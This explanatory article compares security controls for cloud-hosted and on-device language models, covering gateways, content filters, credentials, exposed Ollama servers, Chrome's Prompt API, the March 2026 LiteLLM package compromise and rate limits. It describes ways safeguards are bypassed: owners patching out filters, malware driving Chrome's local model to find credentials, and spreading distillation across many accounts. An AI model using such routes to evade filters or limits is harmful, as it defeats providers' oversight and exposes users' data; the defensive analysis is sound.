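# Security controls for language models in the cloud and on devices

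## Where the model runs and who controls the machine

A language model is a program that reads a text and produces a continuation of it. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training and saves as a file. Anyone who has the weights and compatible software can run the model. Running the model is called inference. The software loads the weights into memory, reads a prompt, and computes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each new token back in before it computes the next. Inference does not change the weights, so a copied file works as well as the original.

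A cloud-hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls and that people reach over a network. In an edge deployment, the model runs on or near the user's device, on hardware that the provider does not control, such as a phone, a laptop or a computer on a factory floor. Most of the familiar safeguards depend on cloud hosting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of model servers exposed to the internet, lists terms of use, rate limits, content filters, telemetry and incident response. It ties all of them to the boundary that requests to a hosted service must cross, which downloaded weights do not have.

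A model can run on a device only if it fits in the device's memory. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that modern models need gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes, more than most consumer devices have. Developers shrink models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization also weakens security. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and Huang and colleagues argue that a crafted prompt can exploit them to get past the model's safety training. Low precision also helps an attacker who can disturb the memory chip. Flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight can change its value by half or reverse its sign, whereas flipping a bit in the fractional part of a 32-bit weight hardly changes its value.

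### The path of a prompt

In the cloud, a prompt goes from the app through a gateway and a filter to the model, the reply returns through a filter, and a log records the exchange. Microsoft's Azure service for hosted models follows this pattern, according to the company's documentation. The app sends its prompt to an address that Microsoft runs (the gateway), and each request carries an identifier for the customer's resource. Classifiers, which are models that score text for specific kinds of harm, evaluate the prompt and reply in real time, and the service filters both according to configured thresholds. The model doesn't store the exchange, so any record of it is in the surrounding systems. Abuse monitoring looks for recurring signs of misuse. If it finds them, it can select a sample of prompts and replies for review, usually by other AI models and, where necessary, by Microsoft employees.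 Text for human review goes into a dedicated data store, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for a modified form of monitoring.

On a device, the shortest path for a prompt runs from the app through a local runtime to the model. The runtime loads the model's weights, does the computation on the device's own processors, and returns the reply directly to the app. A developer can add a filter or a log along this path, but it will run on the same machine as the app and the model. Running a model locally also does not guarantee that the data stay on the device. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which the security consultancy wrote for Google, counts a model as local when the computation takes place on the device that receives the query. An app can meet that definition and still send the prompt elsewhere afterwards.

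### Four forms of edge deployment

A system model service is part of the operating system or browser that runs one shared model and answers requests from apps or web pages. Android's version is AICore, which runs Google's small model Gemini Nano. To get a summary or a suggested reply, an app calls AICore, which checks the input, runs the model, checks the output and returns the text. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini Nano*, AICore also distributes and updates the model, so app developers never have to manage the weights.

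*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes further protections in AICore. The service processes requests from a single app at a time and stores no record of inputs or outputs. It has no direct internet access, and downloads go through a separate open-source component. The paper gives the example of a keyboard app that suggests replies. The code that reads the conversation runs in a sandbox and queries the model for the keyboard, so the app gets suggestions without direct access to the messages.

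Developers who want a different model can bundle one in their app. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Google staff pointed them to LiteRT, a runtime for custom models, as the alternative to the shared model. The developer then chooses the model and any filters, but the app must store a large file on every user's device. Web pages can do something similar. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) mentions language models that run inside the browser to process private text.

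Users can also run a model server themselves, typically with Ollama, an open-source program that downloads models and answers requests from other software. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 reachable hosts in 130 countries. Many were short-lived, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Over 48% advertised that their models could call tools, meaning run code or operate other software, and at least 201 used ready-made instructions that remove safety rules. About a third of the hosts were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. Even on a rented server, the user decides what runs, and the model's developer sees none of it.

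An appliance is a machine, or a rack of them, that runs a model inside a customer's building, such as a factory or a hospital. Huang and colleagues say customers usually choose one because of concerns about control over sensitive data, regulation, delay, and dependence on outside providers. Because many people share an appliance, the customer can put its own gateway in front of it and rebuild much of the cloud path. But Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to language-model systems, that a company running its own servers has to buy, install and configure the firewalls, authentication and rate limits that a cloud provider offers ready-made.

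| Form | Who controls the hardware | Who controls the software | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted model, for comparison | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| System model service | Device owner | Maker of the operating system or browser | The same maker |
| Model bundled in an app | Device owner | App developer | App developer, through new versions |
| Model server the user runs | User, or the company that rents out the server | User | User |
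| Appliance in a customer's building | Customer | Customer, with components from vendors | Vendors supply them, the customer installs them |

These arrangements apply in normal use, but a device owner can overrule the app developer and often the maker of the operating system. The owner here is the person or organisation that holds the hardware and can change its software. On a company laptop, that is the employer.

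### Five attackers

How much a safeguard is worth depends on where the attacker starts.

- A remote caller reaches the model only over a network. In the cloud every customer is one, honest or not. A phone's system model service takes no calls from outside the phone, while an exposed Ollama server takes them from the whole internet.
- A web page or ordinary app runs on the device, inside the limits that the browser or operating system sets. It can use the interfaces it has permission to use, and it cannot open other programs' private files.
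- Malware runs on the device without respecting those limits. It can send prompts as if it were the user and, as Moia and colleagues note, steal chat histories and the keys that give access to the model.
- A thief has the hardware and plenty of time, but no password. Physical access allows measurements of power use or electromagnetic emissions, from which a skilled attacker can sometimes work out what a chip is processing.
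- The device owner has the hardware, the password and the authority to change the software. NCC Group includes "general users" in its list of threat actors, because some of them will want to disable the filters on a proprietary model.

Browser makers have long excluded some of these attacks from their threat models. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, excludes physically local attacks and malicious software that runs outside the browser. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, written about the Edge browser, describes how such attackers can modify the browser's program file or inject code into the browser while it runs, which defeats any check written into the browser.

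### Checks that an attacker cannot go around

The browser makers' line follows from the general principle that a check only constrains people who cannot bypass it. Computer security formalizes this principle as the reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested.

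In the cloud, a content filter runs on a machine that a remote caller cannot alter, and the caller can reach the weights only through the filter, so against that attacker the filter is tamperproof and always invoked. AICore's filter on a phone meets the same two conditions against an ordinary app, which does not hold the weights and can reach the model only through AICore. It meets neither against an owner who can change the system software, because the owner can patch the filter out, or copy the weights and load them into another runtime without a filter. Malware with full control of the operating system can do the same. A filter that an app's developer has bundled with the model is weaker still, since the weights are among the app's own files.

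No filter built on a classifier can meet the requirement of complete testing, wherever it runs, because nobody can try every possible prompt. An unavoidable check can therefore still make mistakes. Remote callers to cloud-hosted models sometimes find wordings that get through, but they cannot switch the filter off.

### The case for the edge

The same principle puts the cloud at a disadvantage when the attacker has inside access to the provider's systems. An administrator at the provider, or an intruder with an administrator's credentials, may be able to read prompts or alter the model from behind the gateway. Moia and colleagues list insiders as a threat, with a severity of 6.3 out of 10, to both of their example systems that send requests to the cloud. They do not list this threat for their on-device chatbot.

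Privacy is the strongest argument for running a model locally. A prompt that never leaves the device cannot leak in transit or from a provider's servers, and there is no shared store from which a thief could steal many customers' prompts at once. Azure keeps such a store for human review but restricts access to it. Reviewers see only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, they need a manager's approval, and they work from secured machines. AICore has no equivalent store. This difference can decide the choice for hospitals and banks because, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe, regulation often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Some newer cloud systems aim to process prompts that even their operator cannot read, which would narrow the privacy advantage of running locally.

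Local models also keep working without a network connection. Google's help page *About Android AICore* describes features that work offline, and NCC Group adds that local inference avoids the slowdowns of a busy cloud service. The privacy gain is limited, though, because an app may keep its own chat history on the device, where malware can steal it. Moia and colleagues rate the severity of such local leaks as high as 6.4.

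### What a severity score can settle

Moia and colleagues compared cloud and on-device models threat by threat. They screened about 2,000 works, kept 198, and modelled four example systems, including a chatbot on a user's device and a cloud-based app. Reverse engineering comes first among their on-device threats. Someone who has the model file can study the model's structure, remove its protections, and send it any number of queries, because no server limits the rate. Those queries make it easier to train an imitation. Side-channel attacks, which use measurements a thief can take, also become easier, and logs become much less useful because malware can disable or change them. Impersonating the user is less severe on the device, with a score of 5.0 compared with 6.4 in the cloud.

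The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The version that Moia and colleagues used combines eight ratings. Four describe the attack: whether it works over a network or needs physical contact, how complex it is, what privileges it requires, and whether a victim has to do something. Another covers whether the damage spreads beyond the component under attack, and the last three grade the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Both 6.4 and 5.0 fall in NVD's medium band.

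Moia and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's need for physical access to the device, although their entry for this threat also allows for malware, which only requires a user willing to install it. Two other entries in the review show how much requiring physical access lowers a score. Copying a model by querying it over a network scores 5.3, while reverse engineering a model on a device scores 4.0. The two ratings differ in only one of eight inputs, which is network access for the first and physical access for the second.

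The reduction in score is fair for a remote attacker, but it doesn't apply to a device's owner, who has held the device from the start. Moia and colleagues also rated every threat with a method from the software-security organisation OWASP, which considers the attacker's motive and how hard the attack is to trace. That method reverses the order, rating reverse engineering high and copying by query low. The researchers describe their scores as "references rather than exact measurements", and the reversal supports that description. The fall from 6.4 to 5.0 is good evidence that a remote impostor has a harder time with an edge deployment, but it doesn't show whether a provider's filters or weights are safe with the people who own the devices.

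### Responsibility moves to the customer

In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026), Microsoft explained that customers who run models at the edge take over trust decisions that cloud providers used to make. In the cloud, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights, whereas at the edge the customer operates more of these layers. An attack such as a malicious firmware update or a prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads) can then happen in the same place that holds the model, the customer's data, the credentials and the controls of physical machinery. The model's provider still bears some of the risk, because its weights are stored on somebody else's hardware.

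Before handing anything over, each side therefore needs evidence that the machine is running approved software and that the model file and its accompanying files come from a trustworthy source. Attestation (signed evidence from the hardware) addresses the first requirement. Microsoft requires both kinds of evidence, since either the machine or the file can be compromised even when the other is sound.

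The problem is hardest at sites without a network connection. They cannot rely on live detection of attacks, new policies from the provider, or the provider's power to revoke access, so verification and enforcement have to happen on site. Where the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence, Microsoft advises postponing the risky operation or checking again before running it.

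## Authentication: accounts and keys in the cloud, app permissions on the device

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A cloud gateway performs both for every request before the prompt reaches the model. On a device, a program that already has the weights can run the model without either check. Otherwise, it sends its request to another program on the same machine that runs the model. The request can be checked at that point, but the checks that device makers have built are much looser than a gateway's.

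### The gateway's checks, in order

The app first opens an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites. The gateway presents a certificate proving that it controls the address the app is connecting to, and the encryption prevents anyone on the network between them from reading the prompt or copying the app's credentials. Some companies configure the gateway to require a certificate from the app as well, so that a machine without one cannot send a request.

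Next, the app presents a credential. The simplest kind is an API key, a long random string that the provider issues to a customer and looks up when a request arrives. Anyone who holds the key can use it. The alternative is a signed token. The app logs in to an identity service, which writes a short statement naming the account, its permissions and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key. The gateway holds the matching public key, so it can detect a forged or altered token without contacting the identity service. These tokens often last an hour or less, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

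The gateway then looks up the account and returns an error, even for a valid key, if the provider has suspended the account or the customer has stopped paying. If the provider serves only certain countries, the gateway also estimates the caller's location from the network address. This estimate is weak evidence because a caller can route traffic through a rented server in a permitted country. Billing details and company records are harder to fake, but providers usually check them at signup rather than at each request.

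The remaining check covers permissions. An account may have access to a small model but not the newest one, or to text replies but not to a tool that runs code. CNCF, the foundation behind the server-management software Kubernetes, argues that such decisions belong in a separate layer in front of the model. Kubernetes can check whether a model server is healthy, but it has no information about whether to allow a given prompt or give the model a particular tool. CNCF applies the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. The rule matters more when a language model decides which tools to use, because its choices are probabilistic.

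If a request passes these checks, the service checks it against the customer's usage quota and runs the content filters. Running the simple checks first also saves money, because rejecting a request takes almost no computation, while inference ties up expensive processors.

### Identity verification and revocation

An email address and a payment card reveal little about a customer. For sensitive uses, such as finding security holes in software or working with dangerous pathogens, a provider can ask for a government identity document, or check that an organisation exists and that the applicant works there. The result is recorded on the account, and the gateway reads that record for each prompt rather than repeating the investigation. Someone who steals a verified customer's key therefore gets the customer's access to these sensitive uses.

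Revocation is the strongest control the gateway has. A customer who discovers a leaked key can delete it, and a provider that discovers abuse can suspend the whole account, which disables all its keys. The next request then fails wherever it comes from, because the weights never left the provider's servers. A signed token, however, keeps working until it expires unless the gateway also checks a list of cancelled tokens, which brings back the lookup that signing was meant to avoid. Revocation also cannot take back replies that the caller has already received.

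Malware authors face the same constraint. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) explains that language models have generally been too large for malware to carry, so malware that uses one has had to call a remote service. Such malware needs a credential that the provider can cancel, and it sends traffic to well-known addresses that defenders can watch.

### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

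A gateway can verify a credential but not who presented it. Developers leave keys in source code that they later publish, or lose them to malware that searches their machines. The thief's requests then look like the customer's, and the customer is billed for them. Customers can limit the damage by giving each app its own key, valid for only one model and only from the customer's network addresses. A stolen key is then less useful, and the customer can cancel it without interrupting other apps.

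An account holder can also resell access by setting up a server that takes prompts from paying strangers and forwards them under the account holder's own key. The provider sees a single customer in a permitted country. It checks the reseller's identity and region but doesn't know who wrote the prompts. Suspending the account cuts off all the buyers until the reseller opens another one.

Someone with enough email addresses and payment cards can create fraudulent accounts and spread a large job over them, so that each account does too little to attract attention. Organisers of distillation campaigns have done this to copy models. Identity verification makes each new account more expensive to obtain, but it does not help when an account changes hands after its original owner has honestly passed the check. These callers all get in without breaking the gateway, so a provider can catch them only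 by what they do afterwards.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Companies that use several providers often route their requests through their own gateway, which holds a key for each provider, so an intruder who takes over the gateway gets all of those keys. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. CNCF describes it as a single interface to more than 100 models, with rate limiting and cost tracking.

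On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's release process. The attackers appear to have used a maintainer's account to bypass that process and upload directly to PyPI.

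The added code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and environment variables, where gateways commonly keep their API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, this happened only when a program loaded the infected component. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, warned that version 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough to trigger the theft. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters.

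Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after a bug in it crashed one of the company's systems, and PyPI quarantined the project at 13:38, about three hours after LiteLLM's start time. The longer estimate is more plausible, since 40 minutes would place the quarantine before the discovery, and Willison also wrote of "just a few hours". LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version to check for exposure. Some of those people did not choose to install LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically as a component.

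The stolen keys still worked at every provider that had issued them, so they had to be revoked on a large scale. LiteLLM told users to treat every credential on an affected machine as compromised and replace it. Users of its hosted service and of its official container image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March through a rebuilt release process, and it now signs its container images so that users can check their origin.

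The incident shows that one bad update to a gateway that checks every request can expose the credentials for everything behind it. Running a model on a device avoids concentrating keys in one place, but it also removes the ability to revoke anyone's access.

### Ollama's open servers

Ollama relies on the network address it listens on to limit who can connect. The default, 127.0.0.1, can be reached only from the machine itself. An owner who wants to use the model from a second device can change this to 0.0.0.0, and Ollama then accepts connections through every network the machine is on. That includes the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall. Home routers usually block incoming connections, so a home server generally can't be reached from the internet unless the router is also set to let them through.

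The local-only address limits where a request can come from, but it doesn't identify the caller. Once the owner changes it, often nothing else restricts access. SentinelLABS found that many of the consistently reachable servers in its scan lacked authentication. Strangers could use them for spam or phishing for free, with the owners paying for the electricity.

Many of the hosts were short-lived, so the total overstates the number of standing targets. The most useful to an attacker were probably a group of about 5,000 that combined high capability with 87% average uptime. Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool use, but that doesn't prove that a stranger can run code on them. An Ollama server returns the model's tool call to the program that sent the prompt, and that program determines whether the tool runs. The danger is greater where the owner has also exposed an application that executes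 the model's tool calls, or one that looks up answers in private documents, since a stranger could ask it which passwords or API keys the documents mention.

Where a server is hosted determines who can shut it down. A cloud company can disable a rented server or block its traffic, even though it didn't install the model, but nobody has comparable power over a computer in someone's home. Telecom and residential networks held about as many of the hosts as the largest cloud companies did. The researchers could not identify the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the classification method.

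An organisation that shares an Ollama server among its staff can put a gateway in front of it and give each employee an account, then cancel the account when the employee leaves. The gateway controls access over the network, but an administrator who can log in to the server itself can bypass it by calling Ollama directly.

### Windows and the unlock token

A system model service can identify apps more easily, because the operating system already tracks which app is which. Windows offers Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model for Copilot+ PCs, which are computers with a dedicated AI chip. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* classes the model as a Limited Access Feature, so developers need special authorization or a token before their apps can use it. They apply to Microsoft for an unlock token through a form.

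According to Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting*, the app also needs a package identity, a name that Windows associates with an installed app, and must declare in its package that it intends to use the system's AI models. The same page notes that experimental releases of the development kit do not require a token. Microsoft at one point recommended these releases to developers having trouble with the token system, but apps built with them cannot go into the Microsoft Store.

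An unlock token looks like an API key but serves a different purpose. An API key is a secret that the provider checks on its own server. Mozilla's *Windows Limited Access Features*, written for Firefox developers about another feature in the same scheme, explains that a token combines the app's identity with values stored on the machine. Other software on the machine can read those values, so the token is hardly a secret. If Phi Silica's tokens work the same way, they give Microsoft some control over which developers ship products with the model, and they keep an ordinary app from using it by accident or without applying. They would not stop malware that imitates an approved app. A device owner can also get around the scheme by turning on the developer settings and using an experimental release.

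### Chrome's rules for web pages

Chrome's Prompt API lets a web page send text, images or audio to the Gemini Nano model on the user's computer and read the reply. Chrome first offered the API to browser extensions, then opened it to ordinary web pages in version 148, in 2026. The page must load over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the page in the main window and embedded frames from the same site have access by default. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, gets access only if the main page grants it.

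The user has only a small role in starting a session. According to Google's guide to built-in AI (2024), a page needs a click, tap or key press first if the model is not yet on the computer; otherwise, the session can start immediately. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, describes a stricter rule under which every new session requires a recent interaction. In tests by Fleshman and Lucas, a browser profile that already had the model started sessions without any click, which matches Google's version.

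The click is also a poor form of consent, because the user may be clicking for some other reason and may not know that it starts a download of several gigabytes. Many computers get the model without that click. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that Chrome began downloading it automatically in spring 2026, which confused and annoyed some users. The download takes up about 4 gigabytes and needs roughly 20 gigabytes of free space, and users can turn the feature off in Chrome's settings. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, once the model is installed, any HTTPS site can run it with no permission prompt, no sign that it is in use and no rate limit.

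A page that misuses the API gains less than malware would, because the page supplies everything the model reads and so cannot use the model to open the user's files. It can still use the visitor's computing power. Cáceres (2025), writing for the group at the web standards body W3C that reviews new features, was concerned that profitable sites would shift their computing costs onto visitors. The rules about embedded frames do not prevent this, because the main page can abuse the model itself or grant access to a company that doesn't deserve it. Cáceres also warned that two sites could compare the progress of a model download to recognise the same user. Cáceres suggested that the browser ask before downloading, state the file size, and show progress in its own window.

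Google went ahead with the API after the reviewers could not agree on a verdict. In *Intent to Ship*, Bogadi (2026) announced that Chrome would enable it for all users and listed the W3C review as "Issues addressed". Another Chromium developer supported the launch but replied that 14 issues from the review were still open. The team answered that it had prioritized problems it could not fix after launch. Mozilla opposed the API at the time, and MDN now lists two browser makers as opposing it.

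There are reasonable arguments against adding a permission prompt. Sites can already load their own models and run them on a visitor's processor without asking, as Cáceres acknowledged, and a shared model at least saves each site from downloading its own. W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2021) also warns that each new prompt makes users more likely to ignore all of them. But these arguments are weaker against a visible indicator or a limit on background use, which don't interrupt the user. A separate proposal, Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser*, would have the browser ask permission for each site and each model, and let users see and withdraw those permissions. Chrome currently has no similar controls for Gemini Nano.

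### Malware that borrows the browser's model

Fleshman and Lucas, of the Army Cyber Institute and NVIDIA, studied a more serious intruder, one who can already run programs with an ordinary user's rights, for example after a successful phishing email. Using only software that comes with the operating system and Chrome, they got Gemini Nano to process the victim's data. Chrome requires a user action before the first download, but this did not stop them.

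The model was good enough to be useful. In a test set full of misleading near-misses, it flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or other credentials, and 65% of its flags were correct. That figure rose to 90% when more ordinary files replaced the near-misses. The researchers also simulated a multi-step theft of a private key. The model completed it in 82% of trials (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan, and in 60% when given only a general aim. The researchers tested on a single laptop and describe the model as unreliable at planning but good at following a plan.

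The attacker in this scenario could already read the user's files without the model. The model makes the attack faster and harder to notice, because it can sort through documents on the device and leave only a small result to send out. Once the model is installed, calling it produces no network traffic. Most importantly for access control, there is no key to revoke and no provider watching for abuse, as there would be with a cloud model.

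Google marked the researchers' report "Won't Fix", in keeping with Chromium's position that malware running outside the browser is beyond its threat model. That leaves the computer's administrator to decide whether to restrict the model. Fleshman and Lucas tested four of Chrome's enterprise policies, settings that an employer can impose on company machines. Two of them stopped the misuse completely. Switching off `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` makes the model unavailable to every page, and `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` can block the download and delete an existing copy. Both also break legitimate features. The other two policies, which restrict the browser's debugging tools, blocked only one of the researchers' methods. None of the four is on by default. An attacker might download another model, but a download of several gigabytes is easier to notice than a few calls to a model that is already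 installed.

Fleshman and Lucas also recommend three changes that browser makers could adopt without widening their threat model. The browser could report model sessions to the employer, tie each downloaded model to the user profile that downloaded it, and show an indicator when the model is running, as it does for the camera. The reports and the indicator would make misuse visible, at least where the malware leaves the browser's own code intact.

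### Substitutes on the device

A model server that one person uses on one machine should start by listening only on a local address. This needs no administration and blocks direct connections from other machines. However, any program on the same machine can still connect, and a web page open in the user's browser can try to send requests to the server. The server should therefore check which site a request came from and refuse requests from sites it doesn't recognise.

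The server can go further by issuing each approved program its own random secret token and rejecting requests without one. If a program turns out to be harmful, the user can cancel its token without affecting the other programs. A gateway offers similar control on a larger scale. This protection depends on the operating system keeping each program's files private from other programs. Phones do this well, but on a traditional desktop, programs running under the same user account can often read each other's files, including tokens.

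App signing identifies an app without a stored secret. The developer signs the app, the operating system verifies the signature, and a system model service can then get the calling app's identity from the operating system. Another app cannot use the same identity without the developer's private key. Signing cannot distinguish one website from another, because the signed program is the browser, and only the browser can tell sites apart. User consent solves this problem if the browser prompts the user about the specific site, but it fails when malware can operate the computer as the user would.

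A security chip protects a private key from theft by creating it and never releasing it. To log the device in, the gateway sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the gateway checks the signature. Malware running on the device can use the chip to sign, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The chip can also require a PIN or fingerprint for each use.

| Substitute | Remote caller | Web page or ordinary app | Malware | Thief | Device owner |
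|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only address | Stops | Stops web pages if the server checks the site, but not apps | Does not stop | Closes the network route to a locked device | Can change the setting |
| Token for each client | Stops callers without a token | Stops, if apps cannot read each other's files | Can copy a token | Stops only if the disk is encrypted | Can issue a token |
| App signing | No effect | Stops unapproved apps, but not web pages | Can take over an approved app | No effect | Can often disable the check |
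| User consent | No effect | Stops if the user refuses | Can act as the user | No effect on a locked device | Gives the consent |
| Key in secure hardware | Stops callers without the device | Stops if the system restricts use of the key | Can use the key but not copy it | Stops if the key needs a PIN | Can use the key but not copy it |

The last row applies mainly to devices that call a cloud service. A local model runs without a login, so a hardware key protects it only if the same key is needed to decrypt the weights. But many apps use a small model on the device for routine work and a larger one in the cloud for the rest. For these apps, a hardware key is better than an API key stored in a file. If someone steals the phone, the provider can cancel that device's access to the cloud model, and the thief can't extract the key to sell it. Anyone who can unlock the phone can still use the small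 model.

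## Rate limits and usage quotas

A caller with a valid key can still send far more requests than the provider expected. A rate limit caps how fast an account can use a model, and a quota caps its total use over a longer period, such as a day or a month. The gateway counts usage in the cloud, but the software that runs the model has to count it on a device.

### The token bucket

Many services limit requests with an algorithm from computer networking called the token bucket. Its tokens are called "permits" here to distinguish them from the tokens of text that a model reads. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits and refills at r permits per second. Each request uses one permit, and the gateway rejects requests when the bucket is empty. The gateway only has to store two numbers per account, the permits left and the time of the last update, and it calculates the refill when the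 next request arrives.

Suppose B is 10 and r is 1 per second. A caller who has been idle for a while sends 12 requests at once, and the gateway accepts 10 and rejects 2. Three seconds later the bucket holds 3 permits. The caller uses 2 of them and then waits 20 seconds. Without a cap the bucket would then hold 21 permits, but it can hold only 10, so the other 11 are lost.

In any period of T seconds, a caller can make at most B + rT requests, using the B permits in a full bucket and the rT permits that arrive during the period. In the example, that is 70 requests in a minute and 86,410 in a day, so the size of the bucket matters a lot over a minute but hardly at all over a day. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, proves this bound and shows that a sender who lets permits overflow cannot make up the loss later.

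The bound applies to every period of length T, whenever it starts. A simple counter that resets at the start of each minute is looser. With a limit of 60 per minute, a caller can send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, or 120 within a few seconds. The internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) adds a second limit, a peak rate p, which stops a sender from using all its saved permits at once. For requests of equal size, this caps the total at 1 + pT as well as at B + rT. With a peak rate of 2 per second, the caller in the example would need nine seconds to use up its saved permits.

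If one person controls N accounts, the maximum rises to N(B + rT). A hundred accounts like the one in the example can make 7,000 requests in a minute. According to the textbook, a burst of the full NB requests happens only if all the buckets empty at the same moment. That is unlikely among unrelated customers, but one person who controls every account can easily arrange it.

### Limits on text, cost and simultaneous requests

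Counting requests is a crude measure of language model use, since a one-line question and a request to summarise a book each count as one. Anthropic therefore limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model, according to its *Rate limits*. The company enforces these limits with token buckets and also caps each customer's monthly spending. The standard limits for its Claude Opus 5.5 model are as follows.

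| Customer tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Whichever limit a customer reaches first takes effect. If each answer is 500 tokens long, a customer on the Start tier reaches the output limit at 800 answers a minute, well below the limit of 4,000 requests. Running at that rate all day would produce 576 million tokens. Even at one dollar per million output tokens, the customer would reach the $500 monthly spending cap in about 21 hours. Over a month, the spending cap is by far the tightest of these limits. A customer who reaches it has to wait for the next month or ask for a higher limit.

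The length of a reply isn't known in advance, and providers handle this differently. Anthropic estimates the input at the start of a request, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. For most models, text that the service has already processed and stored for reuse doesn't count towards the input limit. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute who reuses 80% of the input can therefore process 10 million. OpenAI counts in advance either the longest reply the caller has allowed or an estimate based on the length of the prompt, whichever is greater, so setting a needlessly high maximum uses up the allowance.

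Other limits cap spending. For some accounts, Google limits Gemini API spending in any ten-minute period to $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the higher ones. The lowest paid tier also has an overall cap of $250. A thief with a stolen key would need about four hours to reach that cap, which gives the customer some time to notice.

A limit on simultaneous requests caps how many requests an account can have in progress at once. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* sets the cap at 2,500 for its faster model and 500 for its larger one. A request counts from when the customer sends it until the reply is complete. A cap of 500 therefore allows 25 requests a second if each reply takes 20 seconds, and 250 if each takes 2 seconds. This restricts long requests most, and they occupy a server's memory for the longest time.

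OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, it asks customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Customers whose traffic grows faster can get an error even if they are within their other limits.

A gateway normally returns error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, when an app exceeds its limit, and often includes the number of seconds to wait. The recommended response is exponential backoff, in which the app waits briefly, tries again, and lengthens the wait after each failure. Resending continuously doesn't work at OpenAI, because failed requests also count towards the limit.

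### What the limits protect

The most basic purpose of rate limits is to protect computing capacity. Without them, one customer could fill the servers and slow the service for everyone else. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, observes that in most organisations a developer can overload an internal service by accident far more easily than an outsider can by attacking it. It also warns of cost amplification, in which a request that takes little effort to send makes the service do a lot of computation. Language models are especially vulnerable to this because a one-sentence prompt can make one generate thousands of words.

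Limits also protect customers from large, unexpected bills. NIST describes accidental overuse of expensive AI services as a common problem among organisations that adopt AI, and someone with a stolen key can also run up charges. A spending cap limits how much the customer can lose in a month, but the standard cap for a large customer may be much too high for this purpose. Anthropic lets customers set a lower cap and divide their allowance among workspaces, which are separate areas of an account. A company allowed to spend $200,000 can then give a small internal tool a budget of $100.

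The third purpose is to protect the model from attacks that need many queries. One such attack is distillation, in which someone collects the model's replies and trains another model on them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by a query budget Q (the total number of calls), a data budget D (the number of distinct prompts), and the ways the service lets the attacker interact with the model. Asking the same question 50 times uses 50 calls but only one prompt. Work on the attacker's own computers, including filtering the replies and training the copy, counts toward neither budget. A rate limit caps Q at N(B + rT) for an attacker with N accounts and T seconds.

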